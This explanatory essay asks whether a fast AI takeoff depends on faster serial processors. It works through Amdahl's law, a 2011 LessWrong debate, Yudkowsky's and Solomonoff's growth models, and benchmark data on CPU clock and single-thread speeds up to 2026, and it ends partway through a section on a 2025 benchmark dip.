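# Does a fast AI takeoff need faster serial processors, and what would show that it does not?

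## The question and the exchange that posed it

An AI takeoff is the passage from AI systems roughly as capable as people to systems far more capable. In a *fast takeoff*, this takes months or less. The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine able to surpass any person at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and so could design a better successor. His argument doesn't include a timetable, so anyone who expects the process to take only months has to explain why each round of redesign would be so quick. One explanation was that processors got faster every year, so a mind running on them would think faster every year. Around 2004 the speed of individual processors stopped rising at its old pace, and chipmakers turned to putting more processors side by side. People have disagreed ever since about whether that counts against a fast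 takeoff.

### Serial and parallel computation

A computation is *serial* when each step needs the result of the step before, so the steps have to run one after another. It is *parallel* when many steps can run at the same time on separate processors. Making a loaf of bread is serial because the dough has to be mixed before it rises and has to rise before it bakes. This takes about four hours, which is the *latency*, the time from the start of one operation to its result. A bakery with a hundred bakers and a hundred ovens can make a hundred loaves in the same four hours, so its *throughput*, the total work done per unit of time, is twenty-five loaves an hour. Doubling the bakers and ovens would double the throughput, but each loaf would still take four hours unless one of the stages got faster, for example by using quicker yeast.

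*Serial speed* is how quickly a machine completes steps that it must do one after another. The best-known factor in it is clock speed, the number of cycles a processor runs per second. Adding processors increases throughput, the total work completed in a given time, rather than serial speed.

Most tasks mix the two kinds of work, and the computer architect Gene Amdahl presented the standard argument about such mixtures at a conference in 1967. Amdahl's law, as people now write it for parallel machines, is:

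speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

Here p is the share of the original running time that can be split among processors, and n is the number of processors. If the original running time is 1, the part that cannot be split still takes 1 − p, and the rest, divided among n processors, takes p/n. The new running time is the sum of the two, and dividing the original time by the new one gives the formula for the speed-up.

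Suppose a large order of rolls would take one baker ten hours, of which one hour goes on a single batch of dough and nine go on shaping rolls by hand. Nine bakers finish in two hours, since the dough still takes an hour and the shaping now takes another. That is a speed-up of 5. Ninety bakers need an hour and six minutes, a speed-up of about 9. However many bakers come in, the order takes more than an hour, so with 90% of the work open to sharing, no number of processors makes the task more than 10 times faster. In general the ceiling is 1/(1 − p), and it depends heavily on how much serial work is left over:

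| Share that can be split (p) | 10 processors | 100 processors | 1,000 processors | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8× | 1.98× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 90% | 5.3× | 9.2× | 9.9× | 10× |
| 99% | 9.2× | 50× | 91× | 100× |

The formula sets no such ceiling on the speedup from faster processors. If every processor runs twice as fast, both terms in the denominator halve and the task takes half the time, whatever p is. So an AI whose thinking is mostly serial would gain a lot from faster chips but fairly little from more of them.

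There are two ways around the ceiling, and both matter for AI: taking on a bigger task and changing the method so that p rises. Amdahl's law assumes a job of fixed size, but in 1988 John Gustafson pointed out that people with more processors often tackle larger problems. Suppose the bakery has a hundred bakers and an order big enough to keep them all shaping rolls for nine hours. If a bigger mixer can still make the dough in one hour, they finish in ten hours what would have taken one baker 901 hours, a speed-up of about 90. AI researchers raised p by replacing recurrent neural networks, which process a text one position after another, with transformers, which can process all the positions of a training text at once. The value of p therefore depends on the method as well as the task, and it may rise again if somebody finds a better method.

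### The comment thread

A short version of the dispute over processors and takeoff appears in the comments under a post on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI. Luke Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog, published the post, "Connecting Your Beliefs (a call for help)", on 20 November 2011. In the post, which was not about processors, he described reading Good's paragraph, deciding that an intelligence explosion followed from things he already believed, looking for counterarguments for a week, and then rearranging his life around the conclusion. He wanted to know how people learn to connect their beliefs in this way.

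Several commenters were more interested in the conclusion than in the skill. XiXiDu asked what evidence could ever convince Muehlhauser that an intelligence explosion was unlikely. rwallace defended keeping beliefs in separate compartments, arguing that it protects people from their own mistakes. For example, a man who expects to go to heaven still takes penicillin for his pneumonia. When marchdown asked what the evidence against the Singularity was, rwallace linked to an earlier essay and wrote that nobody can prove a negative, whether about psychic powers or flying saucers. rwallace then asked what would count against the Singularity if present observations do not.

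The thread's usual term was "the Singularity", which covers more than a fast takeoff. The physicist Michael Nielsen divided it into three propositions, which the LessWrong post *What should a reasonable person believe* repeats: people will build computers at least as intelligent as humans, perhaps within a century; these computers will rapidly and repeatedly raise their own intelligence; and the world will change beyond recognition as a result. Nielsen multiplied the probability of the first proposition by the probability of each later one given the one before. The second proposition covers the speed of takeoff but gives no number for "rapidly".

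The longest answer to rwallace was a list of advantages that digital minds might have over human ones, each with the evidence that would count against it. Its writer was very probably Kaj Sotala, a research associate of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, because Sotala, in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, surveyed nearly the same advantages in nearly the same order. (An upload is a human mind copied into software.) A commentator at IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, later called the claim behind that paper the "Decisive Advantage Thesis". The list and rwallace's point-by-point reply ran as follows:

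| Possible advantage | Evidence against it, according to the list | rwallace's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Processing power | The brain is already close to the physical limits | It is not very far from them |
| Serial power | Nobody can increase the serial power of computers any more | This happened some years ago |
| Parallel power | A mind with human-level parallel power gains nothing from more | More is always useful, and people use it too |
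| Better algorithms | The brain's algorithms leave no room for improvement | Finding better ones is hard for people and machines alike |
| New mental modules | Existing modules suffice for every task that matters | As for algorithms |
| Modifiable motivation | People are, or could become, optimal at motivating themselves | Helps against procrastination, but a mind could end up merely stimulating its own reward |
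| Copying | Minds cannot be copied effectively, or extra copies soon add little | Too little computing power at first, and part of the knowledge of any job is specific to that job |
| Perfect co-operation | No mind could co-operate much better than people do | Computers and people will be on a level footing |
| Communication | No mind could communicate much better than people do | Human communication technology has outpaced AI |
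| Transfer of skills | No mind could teach much better than people do | As for copying |
| Freedom from bias | Human biases are minor, or no mind could escape them | Hard to say; deep biases are a reason to distrust forecasts |

rwallace gave figures for processing power. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature (rwallace put it at 4 × 10⁻²¹). A brain that performs 10¹⁸ operations a second on 20 watts uses 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules for each. That is several thousand times the minimum, or less if each operation handles several bits, as rwallace assumed. Even taken at face value, this limits only the work done per joule and does not stop a machine with a larger power supply from thinking faster than a brain.

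The reply to the point about copying bears most directly on the speed of a takeoff. In it, rwallace granted that computing power gets cheaper but argued that this takes time, and that a takeoff that has to wait for it is not fast.

Having set out the list, its writer explained how much of it a sceptic would have to knock down. To exclude a rapid takeover by minds very different from human ones, one would need strong evidence against gains from at least six of the advantages:

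- increased serial power
- increased parallel power
- improved algorithms
- new mental modules
- copyability
- transfer of skills

The writer thought such evidence was hard to find, and demanded especially strong evidence about serial power. A trend of hardware gains coming mostly from parallel processing would not be enough. The sceptic would also have to show that a deep physical limit that nobody can overcome causes the trend.

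rwallace rejected this demand, arguing that serial speed had already stopped increasing, so the evidence met the list's own test. rwallace granted that nobody could prove serial speed would never rise again, but if the other side required that proof, then "no sequence of observations whatsoever could possibly count as evidence against the Singularity."

XiXiDu questioned the list's starting assumption instead, asking whether its writer was placing the burden of proof on sceptics and treating a rapid takeover as the null hypothesis, the view that stands until somebody refutes it. If so, XiXiDu wanted to know what evidence justified that. XiXiDu thought that people who make up conjectures and leave others to disprove them end up favouring the possibilities with the highest stakes over problems supported by real evidence. XiXiDu also thought that computing resources were mostly irrelevant, and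 that anyone predicting a rapid takeover needed to show that recursive self-improvement, in which a system improves its own design and uses each improvement to make more, is possible and would dramatically speed up the discovery of things nobody yet knows to look for.

After the exchange had drifted, a commenter called lessdazed argued that designed minds would surely come to communicate better than human ones, whose evolution had been constrained by food supply and head size. rwallace answered with Amdahl's law. If communication takes up a tenth of the time a job needs, making it infinitely better saves only that tenth. The law applies to laboratories and companies as well as to chips, and a sceptic can use it against any single advantage on the list.

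The other part of the exchange concerned the default view. Giles, another commenter, asked how anyone can be "skeptical" of a whole spread of probabilities over possible futures, given that something will happen. In reply, rwallace said that people should shift towards futures that resemble the past and away from futures that resemble a story, especially one in which they are a hero. Nornagest objected that people can fit almost any future into a story. In Nornagest's view, the tendency to find detailed stories too believable was a good reason to doubt a specific timetable but a poor reason to doubt the general idea.

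### Two claims

Two different claims run together in this thread, and in much of the later argument:

- **Claim A:** a fast takeoff needs rising serial speed.
- **Claim B:** a fast takeoff will happen.

Somebody who says "processors have stopped getting faster, so there will be no fast takeoff" is assuming, without stating it, that a fast takeoff needs faster serial processors. If that assumption is true, a lasting stall in serial speed rules out a fast takeoff. If it is false, the stall cannot rule one out, though it might still make one less likely, because rising serial speed could help without being necessary.

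None of the three main participants asserted A. The list's writer came close to denying it, because if a sceptic has to refute six advantages to rule out a rapid takeover, refuting only one, such as serial power, does not rule it out. Even the deep physical limit, the hardest piece of evidence the writer asked for, would therefore have closed only one route in six. Sotala's own work gives hardware a larger part in the timing, however. *Relative advantages of uploads, artificial general intelligences, and other digital minds*, a draft of the survey, includes the shape of hardware growth curves among the core influences on how quickly a digital mind could exploit its advantages. For rwallace the stall was one consideration among many, and the replies on algorithms and copying would stand even if clock speeds began to climb again. XiXiDu dismissed computing resources altogether and still doubted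 the Singularity, in effect rejecting A without accepting B.

Claim A also needs care about which speed has to rise. The stall was in processors, but a takeoff would depend on how quickly a running AI model answers, how long a new model takes to train, and how long a research project must wait for one result before starting the next step. All three involve serial work, and each can get faster at a constant clock speed if engineers organise that work better. They can also hit limits that a faster clock would not remove, such as an experiment that takes a month. A convincing account of a fast takeoff on chips of constant speed would defeat Claim A, but Claim B would still need its own evidence.

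## How faster processors were supposed to produce a runaway

People who accept Claim A usually imagine a runaway in which AI researchers design faster chips, move onto those chips, and therefore design the next ones sooner. Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, briefly described this in his 1996 essay "Staring into the Singularity". *The Singularity*, by the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), quotes the premise: "Computing speed doubles every two subjective years of work." Subjective time is time as the researcher experiences it, so a mind running at twice human speed gets through two subjective years in one calendar year.

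### The four-year series

Suppose AI systems reach human level and start designing processors at human speed. After two years they have doubled processor speed, and they start running on the new processors. The next doubling also takes two subjective years, but the systems now think twice as fast, so it takes only one calendar year. The doubling after that takes six months.

| Doubling | Calendar time it takes | Total time so far | Speed afterwards |
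|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 years | 2 years | 2× |
| 2nd | 1 year | 3 years | 4× |
| 3rd | 6 months | 3.5 years | 8× |
| 4th | 3 months | 3.75 years | 16× |
| 5th | 1.5 months | 3.875 years | 32× |
| 10th | 1.4 days | 3.996 years | 1,024× |

The total time is a geometric series in which each term is half the one before:

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 / (1 − 1/2) = 4 years

After n doublings, 4/2ⁿ calendar years remain, and an unlimited number of further doublings fit into that time. The researchers would notice no acceleration, since each doubling still takes two years as they experience it. Progress is fairly slow for most of the four calendar years. Reaching eight times human speed takes three and a half years, and everything that would count as a fast takeoff happens in the last six months.

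Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a blog post, gave a version in which the researchers get each improvement as soon as they make it. Let y be the subjective time that has passed and t the calendar time. If computer speed grows exponentially with research, then in suitable units it equals e^y. Speed is also the rate at which subjective time passes, so

dy/dt = e^y, which gives y = −ln(C − t)

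Here C is a constant, and y goes to infinity when t reaches C. With a doubling every two subjective years, that happens after about 2.9 years instead of 4, because nobody has to wait for a full doubling before moving to a better chip.

Past data can't show whether this equation is right. Chip speeds grew exponentially with both calendar time and the time researchers spent thinking and experimenting, and for human researchers the two are the same. Yudkowsky preferred to describe the growth in terms of research time because research, rather than the mere passage of time, causes chips to improve.

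Chalmers called the process a *speed explosion* and distinguished it from Good's intelligence explosion, in which each machine designs a more intelligent one. Either could happen without the other. For example, Chalmers considers a case where a 10% gain in intelligence leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Those gains compound to only about 21%, but the machines could still keep getting faster. Machines could also keep designing more intelligent successors that all run at the same speed. Chalmers thought the two ideas work well together. If every two subjective years of work produce a machine that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, speed and intelligence both pass every finite level within four years. He added that physics wouldn't allow this to continue forever, though it might allow both to go far beyond human levels.

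### More researchers instead of faster ones

Chalmers credits the speed argument to Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of the mathematical theory of inductive inference. However, the equations in Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) are about the number of researchers and the price of computing, and do not include processor speed.

In this model, c is the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, with the human community set at 1. The amount of computing that a dollar buys is x, which also starts at 1, and R is the yearly spending on AI researchers. Solomonoff assumed that

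dc/dt = R·x
d(ln x)/dt = A·c

The first equation means that the community grows by whatever the money buys. The second means that computing gets cheaper at a percentage rate proportional to the size of the community. Solomonoff took the price of computing to halve every four years with human researchers alone, which makes A equal to (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173. The two equations combine into

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

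The growth rate rises with the square of c, so the community reaches infinite size in a finite time for any positive R. This takes between four and five years if R is 1, meaning that a year's spending at the starting price would buy the equivalent of the whole human community. It takes about eleven years if R is 0.1, and a little over twenty-one if R is 0.01.

Solomonoff guessed that hardware equal to one human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so ten thousand such machines, which he treated as roughly equivalent to the community, would have cost $100 billion. After forty years of repeated halving, they would cost about $100 million. Spending $10 million a year from then on corresponds to R = 0.1, which gives the eleven years. He took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down near that point, and expected the community to grow to about 100 times its original size instead. He worried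 most about the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper, because this had so far depended on radically new technologies such as the transistor and the integrated circuit.

A stall in clock speeds doesn't directly undermine Solomonoff's model as long as a dollar keeps buying more computing. He even expected large parallel machines to be the cheapest way to match the brain. His model does assume that research can be split efficiently among more researchers, since doubling the community doubles the rate of progress. The 1996 series doesn't depend on that assumption, because faster thinking also shortens serial work.

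### What happens when a premise fails

The series rests on four premises:

- The researchers run on the chips they design.
- Each doubling needs the same amount of subjective effort.
- Factories and laboratories speed up along with the researchers.
- Serial speed can keep doubling.

The next table changes one premise at a time and shows how long ten doublings of speed would take. Ten doublings would make the researchers about a thousand times faster, except in the second row, where only their computers would speed up.

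| Change | Successive doublings | Time for ten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 years, 1 year, 6 months, … | 4 years |
| People do the research | 2 years each | 20 years |
| Each doubling needs 1.5 times the effort of the last | 24, 18, 13.5 months, … | 7.5 years |
| Each doubling needs twice the effort of the last | 2 years each | 20 years |
| Factories and tests take up a fixed 3 months each time | 24, 13.5, 8.25 months, … | 6 years |
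| Serial speed stops rising after three doublings | 2 years, 1 year, 6 months, then none | Never |
| Serial speed has already stopped rising | None | Never |

If people do the research, faster chips don't make them think faster, so there is no feedback loop and chip speed grows only exponentially, as it did in the twentieth century.

The premise about effort has a threshold. If each doubling needs q times as much subjective work as the one before, and the researchers are twice as fast by then, each doubling takes q/2 times as long in calendar time. The total time is finite only if q is below 2, and with a first doubling of two years it is 4/(2 − q) years. At q = 2 the extra speed exactly cancels the extra work, and above 2 each doubling takes longer than the last.

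If a factory takes three months to build and test a chip, however quickly the designers think, no doubling of speed can take less than three months. Speed then never becomes infinite in a finite time, but it still ends up growing about sixteenfold a year. *Sustained Strong Recursion* avoids this limit by assuming that the researchers' robots speed up too. If sensors and robots hold the work back, the post replaces the curve for chips with the slower curve for those machines.

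The last premise matters most because the other three cannot make up for losing it. If serial speed stops rising after three doublings, the researchers stay at eight times human speed. If it stops before human-level AI exists, they finish their first two years of work and have no faster chip to move to. They may have designed a chip with twice as many processors, which would let more of them work, as in Solomonoff's model. But none of them would think faster unless extra processors could shorten the steps of a single mind's thinking.

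The same temporary stall is much more serious if it comes early. *Sustained Strong Recursion* considers a case in which chip progress would stall for ten years under human designers. Researchers already running at 64 times human speed would do those ten years of work in about eight weeks, whereas researchers at human speed would need the full ten years. The slowdown around 2004 was an early stall, because it came long before anyone had human-level AI researchers to run on the chips.

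Yudkowsky allowed that a simulated mind could keep getting faster for a while after processors stopped doing so, if it ran on more of them. The brain's billions of neurons work at the same time, but a computer with too few processors has to simulate many neurons in turn, so adding processors shortens each step of thought. This can speed up the mind only a limited number of times, because adding processors stops helping once every part of the simulation that can run separately does so.

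### Whether chip designers wait for their computers

Chip engineers already use computers, but Yudkowsky argued in *Sustained Strong Recursion* that the loop was barely running before any AI joined it. He proposed a test: change the engineers' computers and see how the rate of progress changes. He guessed that if Intel's engineers in 2008 had only had computers from 1998, a doubling that normally took eighteen months would have taken nineteen, and that with sealed computers from 2018 it would have taken seventeen. He thought that neither the serial speed of the engineers' computers nor the price of computing limited their research.

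The result is very different if the engineers themselves run on the chips. Chips from six doublings ahead make everything they do 64 times faster. Yudkowsky called this scenario "not the tiniest bit realistic". He wanted to illustrate a strong feedback loop, and he thought that considering only faster researchers left out the harder and more interesting possibility of smarter ones.

Yudkowsky said he didn't know how Intel worked and invited correction. A commenter called Jed, who had spent two years in process engineering there, replied that more computing power did speed up progress, probably in close to direct proportion. The speed of a chip depends on its critical paths, the slowest chains of signals that must finish within a clock cycle. Engineers find these paths with realistic physics simulations, and better simulations let them leave smaller safety margins. Jed added that Intel couldn't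 simply replace fast processors with a larger number of slow ones, because parallel software was hard to write and even harder to change.

When asked for a number, Jed guessed that computers from ten years in the future would make chip design cycles hundreds of times faster. This estimate didn't cover development of the manufacturing process, which determines how many transistors fit on a chip. That development takes a lot of physical experimentation, and Jed cautiously assumed that better computers wouldn't speed it up at all. Jed based the estimate on experience doing the work as a former employee, not on a measurement. Yudkowsky replied that he'd had no idea chip design depended so heavily on physical simulation.

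Jed's account implies that the feedback from computers to chip design is stronger than Yudkowsky had supposed, but it also raises a new problem for the 1996 series. Jed said that design cycles had stayed about the same length while chips became hundreds of times more complex, because the extra complexity used up the extra computing power. If that continues, each new generation of chips will need about as much calendar time for simulation as the last, and AI designers would have to wait for it even if they thought a thousand times faster. Simulation would then set a minimum time for each doubling, like the slow factory in the table.

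Yudkowsky also noticed that serial speeds had flattened and asked whether this would slow chip progress overall. It should have if the simulations needed ever more steps in a strict order. Jed expected Intel to keep up for the most part, since programmers could already spread well-structured calculations over dozens of processors, and often hundreds, with almost no loss of efficiency. Jed thought major new ways of simulating chips would suffer, because they required rewriting the software. Another commenter found this hard to believe, because parallel software would have to improve at just the right rate to keep chip progress on its old course. Progress should falter if the software improved more slowly, and Intel could buy more computers and get ahead if it improved more quickly. The objection makes it less likely that simulation alone set the pace of the industry, though it doesn't show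 that simulation is quick.

### A lead over neurons

Five years later, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) had given up the argument from ever-faster chips. He recalls that at seventeen he used to ask what would happen to Moore's law, the regular doubling of what chips can do, once computers were doing the research. He now doubted that Moore's law would matter much. He expected most of the gains to come from better algorithms, and he thought an AI would sooner spread onto existing computers than wait for a factory to make new ones. He also noted that even Intel, despite its new factories, had not raised serial speeds very much since 2004. He still expected an intelligence explosion, so he held something close to Claim B while rejecting Claim A.

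Yudkowsky still thought speed was valuable, for a reason unrelated to growth. Some discoveries have to come after others, and he called the length of such a chain "serial causal depth". He observed that Intel had not hired twice as many researchers and brought out new chips twice as fast, which suggests that its later discoveries depended on its earlier ones. Carl Shulman, commenting on a draft, pointed out that Intel might also have been waiting for discoveries made elsewhere. If Intel's discoveries did depend on one another, a fast mind could work through such a chain sooner than a large number of slow minds could.

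Computers already carry out serial steps much faster than neurons do. A neuron fires about a hundred times a second, so anything a person does in one second can involve at most about a hundred neural steps in a row. Yudkowsky estimated that a 2013 processor could carry out about 10¹⁴ serial operations a day, or roughly a billion a second, which is about ten million times a neuron's rate.

An AI on such a processor would think less than ten million times faster than a person, because one operation does far less than one round of firing across a brain. If the AI needed 100,000 operations in a row to do what the brain does in one neural step, it would think at 100 times human speed and get through fifty years' worth of thought in six months. If it needed ten million, it would think at human speed.

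A constant speed lead over humans doesn't depend on chips getting faster, since neurons aren't getting faster either. It doesn't produce a runaway by itself, because a mind running at 100 times human speed does the same amount of thinking every month. But a fast takeoff, as defined here, only has to happen within months, and a large constant lead could be enough for that.

Several arguments about speed require only that AI think faster than people. To argue that superintelligence would soon follow the first machines smarter than people, Chalmers adds the premise that those machines will run on much faster hardware than human brains. He doesn't require the hardware to keep improving, although his "soon" can mean decades. Sotala's case for serial power also relies on AI being faster than people. According to the summary at IEET, people perceive the world on a characteristic timescale, an AI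 could run on a much shorter one, and even a small advantage per second adds up over time. For example, a mind that thinks 10% faster than its rivals gains more than a month on them every year.

Even so, the first capable AI might not have such a lead. Yudkowsky considered that it might need a large share of the world's computing power just to think slowly, in which case nobody could speed it up quickly by adding machines. He couldn't rule this out, but he thought an AI this inefficient would have a lot to gain from better algorithms. An early design would probably take many unnecessary serial steps, he thought, and removing them could make it think far faster on the same chips, though perhaps only once.

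Fast thinking might also be of little use without fast instruments. Yudkowsky's example is astronomy, where doubling the speed of every astronomer's thoughts would mostly mean more waiting for telescope time. Theoretical mathematics, by contrast, needs almost no equipment. He thought most research was limited by the speed of researchers rather than equipment, because particle accelerators and large telescopes run around the clock but most laboratories close at night so that people can sleep. This is reasonable evidence about laboratories staffed by people, but weaker evidence about minds a hundred times faster, because equipment that easily keeps up with a person may not keep up with them. Yudkowsky accepted that such minds could spend much of their time waiting and that building new instruments takes longer than writing new software, but he expected the total delay to seem fairly short to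 an outside observer.

rwallace's point that serial speed had stopped rising therefore counts against the 1996 series much more than against a constant lead over neurons. To rule out the lead as well, a sceptic would have to show that capable AI systems need too many steps in a row to think much faster than people, or that the work they do would leave them waiting for something else.

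## Whether the serial speed of processors is still rising

In 2011, rwallace wrote that serial speed had stopped increasing. This was nearly true of clock speed but false of *single-thread performance*, which is how fast a processor works through one stream of instructions. Single-thread performance depends on clock speed, the work done in each cycle, and the time spent waiting for data from memory. A third measure, total performance, adds up the work of all the *cores*, the separate processing units on one chip. Single-thread performance matters most for Claim A because extra cores don't speed up serial steps.

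| Measure | Growth before about 2004 | Growth since |
|---|---|---|
| Clock speed | About 37% a year | About 3% a year to 2024, none since |
| Single-thread performance | Between 14% and over 50% a year, depending on the sample | About 20% a year at first, about 10% now |
| Total performance | Faster than single-thread performance | At the old pace until about 2015, then slower |

### Clock speeds since the 1990s

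At the start of 1995, Intel's Pentium, the leading chip for personal computers, ran at 100 megahertz (MHz), or 100 million cycles a second. The fastest chip Linley Gwennap listed in the trade journal *Microprocessor Report* that January was Digital's Alpha 21164, at 300 MHz. According to *Technologies and Computing Paradigms* (2022), clock speeds rose 200-fold between Intel's 386 of 1986 and its Pentium 4 of 2003. That works out to about 37% a year.

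In February 2004 a mainstream Pentium 4 ran at 3.2 gigahertz (GHz). Intel cancelled its next two single-core designs that year, and the Core 2 Duo E6300 that it sold in 2006 ran at only 1.87 GHz. *A Detailed Historical and Statistical Analysis of the Influence of Hardware Artifacts* (Wang, Furman and colleagues, 2024) gives average clock speeds for machines that manufacturers tested with benchmarks from SPEC, an industry body. The average rose from 319 MHz for the 1995 benchmark to 2,220 MHz for the 2000 version, but then only to 2,519 MHz for the 2006 version and 2,571 MHz for the 2017 version.

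The record clock speed kept rising for longer than the average. In March 2024, Intel (2024) announced the Core i9-14900KS, a desktop chip that reaches 6.2 GHz as sold, a little under twice the clock speed of the 2004 Pentium 4. If clock speeds had kept rising by 37% a year, the chip would have run at about 1,600 GHz.

In June 2026 no consumer chip on sale had beaten the 2024 record for factory clock speed, according to Clubic's *Les Ryzen Zen 6 dépasseront les 6,5 GHz*. Intel's following flagship, the Core Ultra 9 285K, reached 5.7 GHz, and Cnews.cz's *Kompletní specifikace nové generace procesorů Intel unikly* puts the 2026 refresh of that line at 5.5 GHz. The generation due in February 2027 will also reach only 5.5 GHz if the leaked table in Tom's Hardware's *7 new Intel Nova Lake-S Core Ultra 4000-series CPUs detailed* is right. AMD's fastest current desktop chips reach 5.7 GHz. Its next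 generation may pass 6 GHz, but Hardwareluxx's *AMD Zen 6* traces that figure to a forum post that AMD hasn't confirmed. The highest rumoured speed, 6.5 GHz, would beat the 2024 record by only 5%.

Phone chips and AI chips run more slowly. Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5, a phone chip from late 2025, reaches 4.6 GHz. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, stays just under 2 GHz because its designers used the power to run thousands of small units at once.

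### Single-thread performance

A chip can get faster without a faster clock if it does more in each cycle. Preshing (2012), in *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance*, gives adjusted benchmark scores that make this easy to see:

| Chip | Date | Clock speed | Score | Score per GHz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentium 4 | February 2004 | 3.2 GHz | 8.1 | 2.5 |
| Core 2 Duo E6300 | July 2006 | 1.87 GHz | 11.4 | 6.1 |
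| Pentium G850 | June 2011 | 2.9 GHz | 31.7 | 10.9 |

The last of these chips had a slower clock than the first and was almost four times as fast.

These scores come from SPECint, a set of ordinary programs such as a compiler and a file compressor. A machine's score is the geometric mean of its speedups over a reference machine on each program. SPEC replaces the programs every few years, so building a long series requires converting scores between versions, using machines that ran both.

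People who have done this agree that growth slowed, but they disagree about how fast it was before:

| Source | Machines | Period | Growth a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) | Successive processors since 1985 | To about 2004 | Over 50% | Under 1.7 years |
| Preshing | Mainstream chips | 1996–2004 | 52% | 1.7 years |
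| Preshing | Mainstream chips | 2004–2012 | 21% | 3.6 years |
| The Shape of Code's *Relative performance of computers since the 1990s* | Average desktop-like systems | 1992 version | 26.2% | 3.0 years |
| The Shape of Code | Same | 1995 version | 25.9% | 3.0 years |
| The Shape of Code | Same | 2000 version | 14.2% | 5.2 years |
| The Shape of Code | Same | 2006 version | 13.9% | 5.3 years |
| The Shape of Code | Same | 2017 version | 10.5% | 6.9 years |

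The doubling time is ln 2 / ln(1 + g), where g is the yearly growth rate. Preshing used 5,052 results from 715 chip models and drew the trend line by eye through the mainstream ones. A March 2026 analysis on The Shape of Code, a software engineering blog, fits a separate line to the results for each version of the benchmark.

The growth figures for 1996 to 2004 differ widely. Preshing's line rises 28-fold over those eight years, while the blog's rates compound to only about fourfold. A curve that Wang and colleagues fitted to the same kind of data doubles six times, a 64-fold rise.

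Part of the explanation is that the lines follow different machines. Hennessy (2020), for example, plots only the highest score of each year, whereas the blog averages all the desktop-like machines that were tested, including cheap and ageing models. An average can also grow more slowly than the speed of any kind of machine in it if the mix shifts toward slower ones. Gwennap estimated that the leading workstation chips of the 1990s were about twice as fast as Intel's on integer programs. If both kinds became 28 times faster over eight years while the sample went from all workstations to all Intel machines, the average would rise only 14-fold, or 39% a year. A change in the mix could explain some of the gap, but hardly all of it.

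Converting scores between benchmark versions also affects measured growth. An earlier post, The Shape of Code's *CPU frequency not relevant to SPEC benchmark performance*, converts 2006 scores to 2017 scores by raising them to the power 0.94, which turns growth of 50% a year into 46%. Several such conversions in a row would lower the measured growth in the early years further. Improvements in compilers, which translate programs into machine instructions, raise measured growth. Gwennap estimated the growth of Intel's chips at 50% a year after mostly removing the effect of better compilers, and thought that compilers added another 5 to 10 percentage points.

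The early rate is therefore uncertain, but the recent rate is less so. Wang and colleagues' curve puts the doubling that ended in October 2020 at 66 months, or about 13% a year, and the next at 78 months, or about 11% a year. The blog's 10.5% is close to both, although the two analyses differ widely on the 1990s. A reader of the blog said in 2025 that a new high-end PC was about twice as fast as one from seven years earlier, which also comes to about 10% a year.

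At these rates, the 1996 series takes much longer. Its total time is twice the length of the first doubling, so if the first doubling takes seven years instead of two, the series takes about fourteen years instead of four. Doublings have also been getting longer. The last few on Wang and colleagues' curve take 45, 55, 66 and 78 months, each about a fifth longer than the one before. If each doubling needs 1.2 times as much work as the last and the first takes 6.5 years, the total is about sixteen years. The true total is probably longer, because chip companies' design teams grew over this period, so the doubling times understate how much extra work each doubling took.

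### How several cores can raise a single-thread score

Some of the measured growth comes from using more cores rather than faster serial processing. SPEC lets testers use compilers that automatically split parts of a program among several cores, as long as they declare it. The program then finishes sooner even though no core is faster. The best-known example is libquantum, a program in the 2006 benchmark that simulates a quantum computer and spends much of its time in a loop that is easy to split. If sixteen cores make one of that benchmark's twelve integer programs sixteen times faster and leave the rest unchanged, the overall score is multiplied by 16^(1/12), a 26% increase.

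Leaving out the affected results would have removed every Intel Core i3, i5 and i7, so Preshing instead dropped the six programs that gained most from splitting and averaged the rest. Including those six programs raised most of the 2006-version scores by up to 25%, but it also changed the conversion from the older versions, so the overall trend stayed about the same.

SPEC left libquantum out of its 2017 version, but Wang and colleagues found that 99.93% of the runs meant to time a single task still used automatic splitting across cores. The average machine in that sample had 16.5 cores, up from 8.3 for the 2006 version. They also estimated that splitting is associated with scores about nine times higher. Their calculation didn't include the date, though, and newer machines are both faster and more likely to use splitting, so most of that factor has other causes. Still, if compilers make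 any use of the extra cores, 10.5% a year is more likely to overestimate than underestimate the growth in a single core's speed.

The same problem affects a striking result about clock speed. The earlier Shape of Code post analysed 9,161 results from the 2017 benchmark and fitted the formula

score ∝ (memory bandwidth)^0.72 × (clock speed)^0.2

with a separate constant for each family of processors. *Memory bandwidth* is how much data the memory can deliver per second. Going from the slowest clock in the sample to the fastest, 1.7 to 4.7 GHz, raises the predicted score by about 22%, while going from the lowest bandwidth to the highest doubles it. The post treats the benchmark as a test of one core, but a run that uses many cores needs much more bandwidth, so splitting may account for part of this. The listed clock speeds are also probably base speeds rather than the higher ones that a chip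 reaches when only one core is busy. The result is good evidence that memory matters, but it doesn't show that a faster clock would be useless.

Intel's latest desktop refresh improves its processors mostly by means other than a higher clock speed. Intel gave the new chips four more cores, a link between the processor and the memory controller that runs up to 900 MHz faster, and a software tool that rearranges existing programs so that the processor completes more instructions per cycle. The faster link and the software tool can speed up a single chain of steps, but probably not by much. TechInsights' *Intel and AMD Refresh Desktop SoCs* (2026) calls the gains from both companies' refreshes modest.

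### PassMark's dip in 2025

In early 2025, processors briefly appeared to be getting slower. PassMark, which collects benchmark results from users, reported that average scores had fallen 0.5% for desktops and 3.4% for laptops since 2024, the first such drop in about twenty years of records. TechSpot (2025) suggested that AMD and Intel might have reached a plateau.

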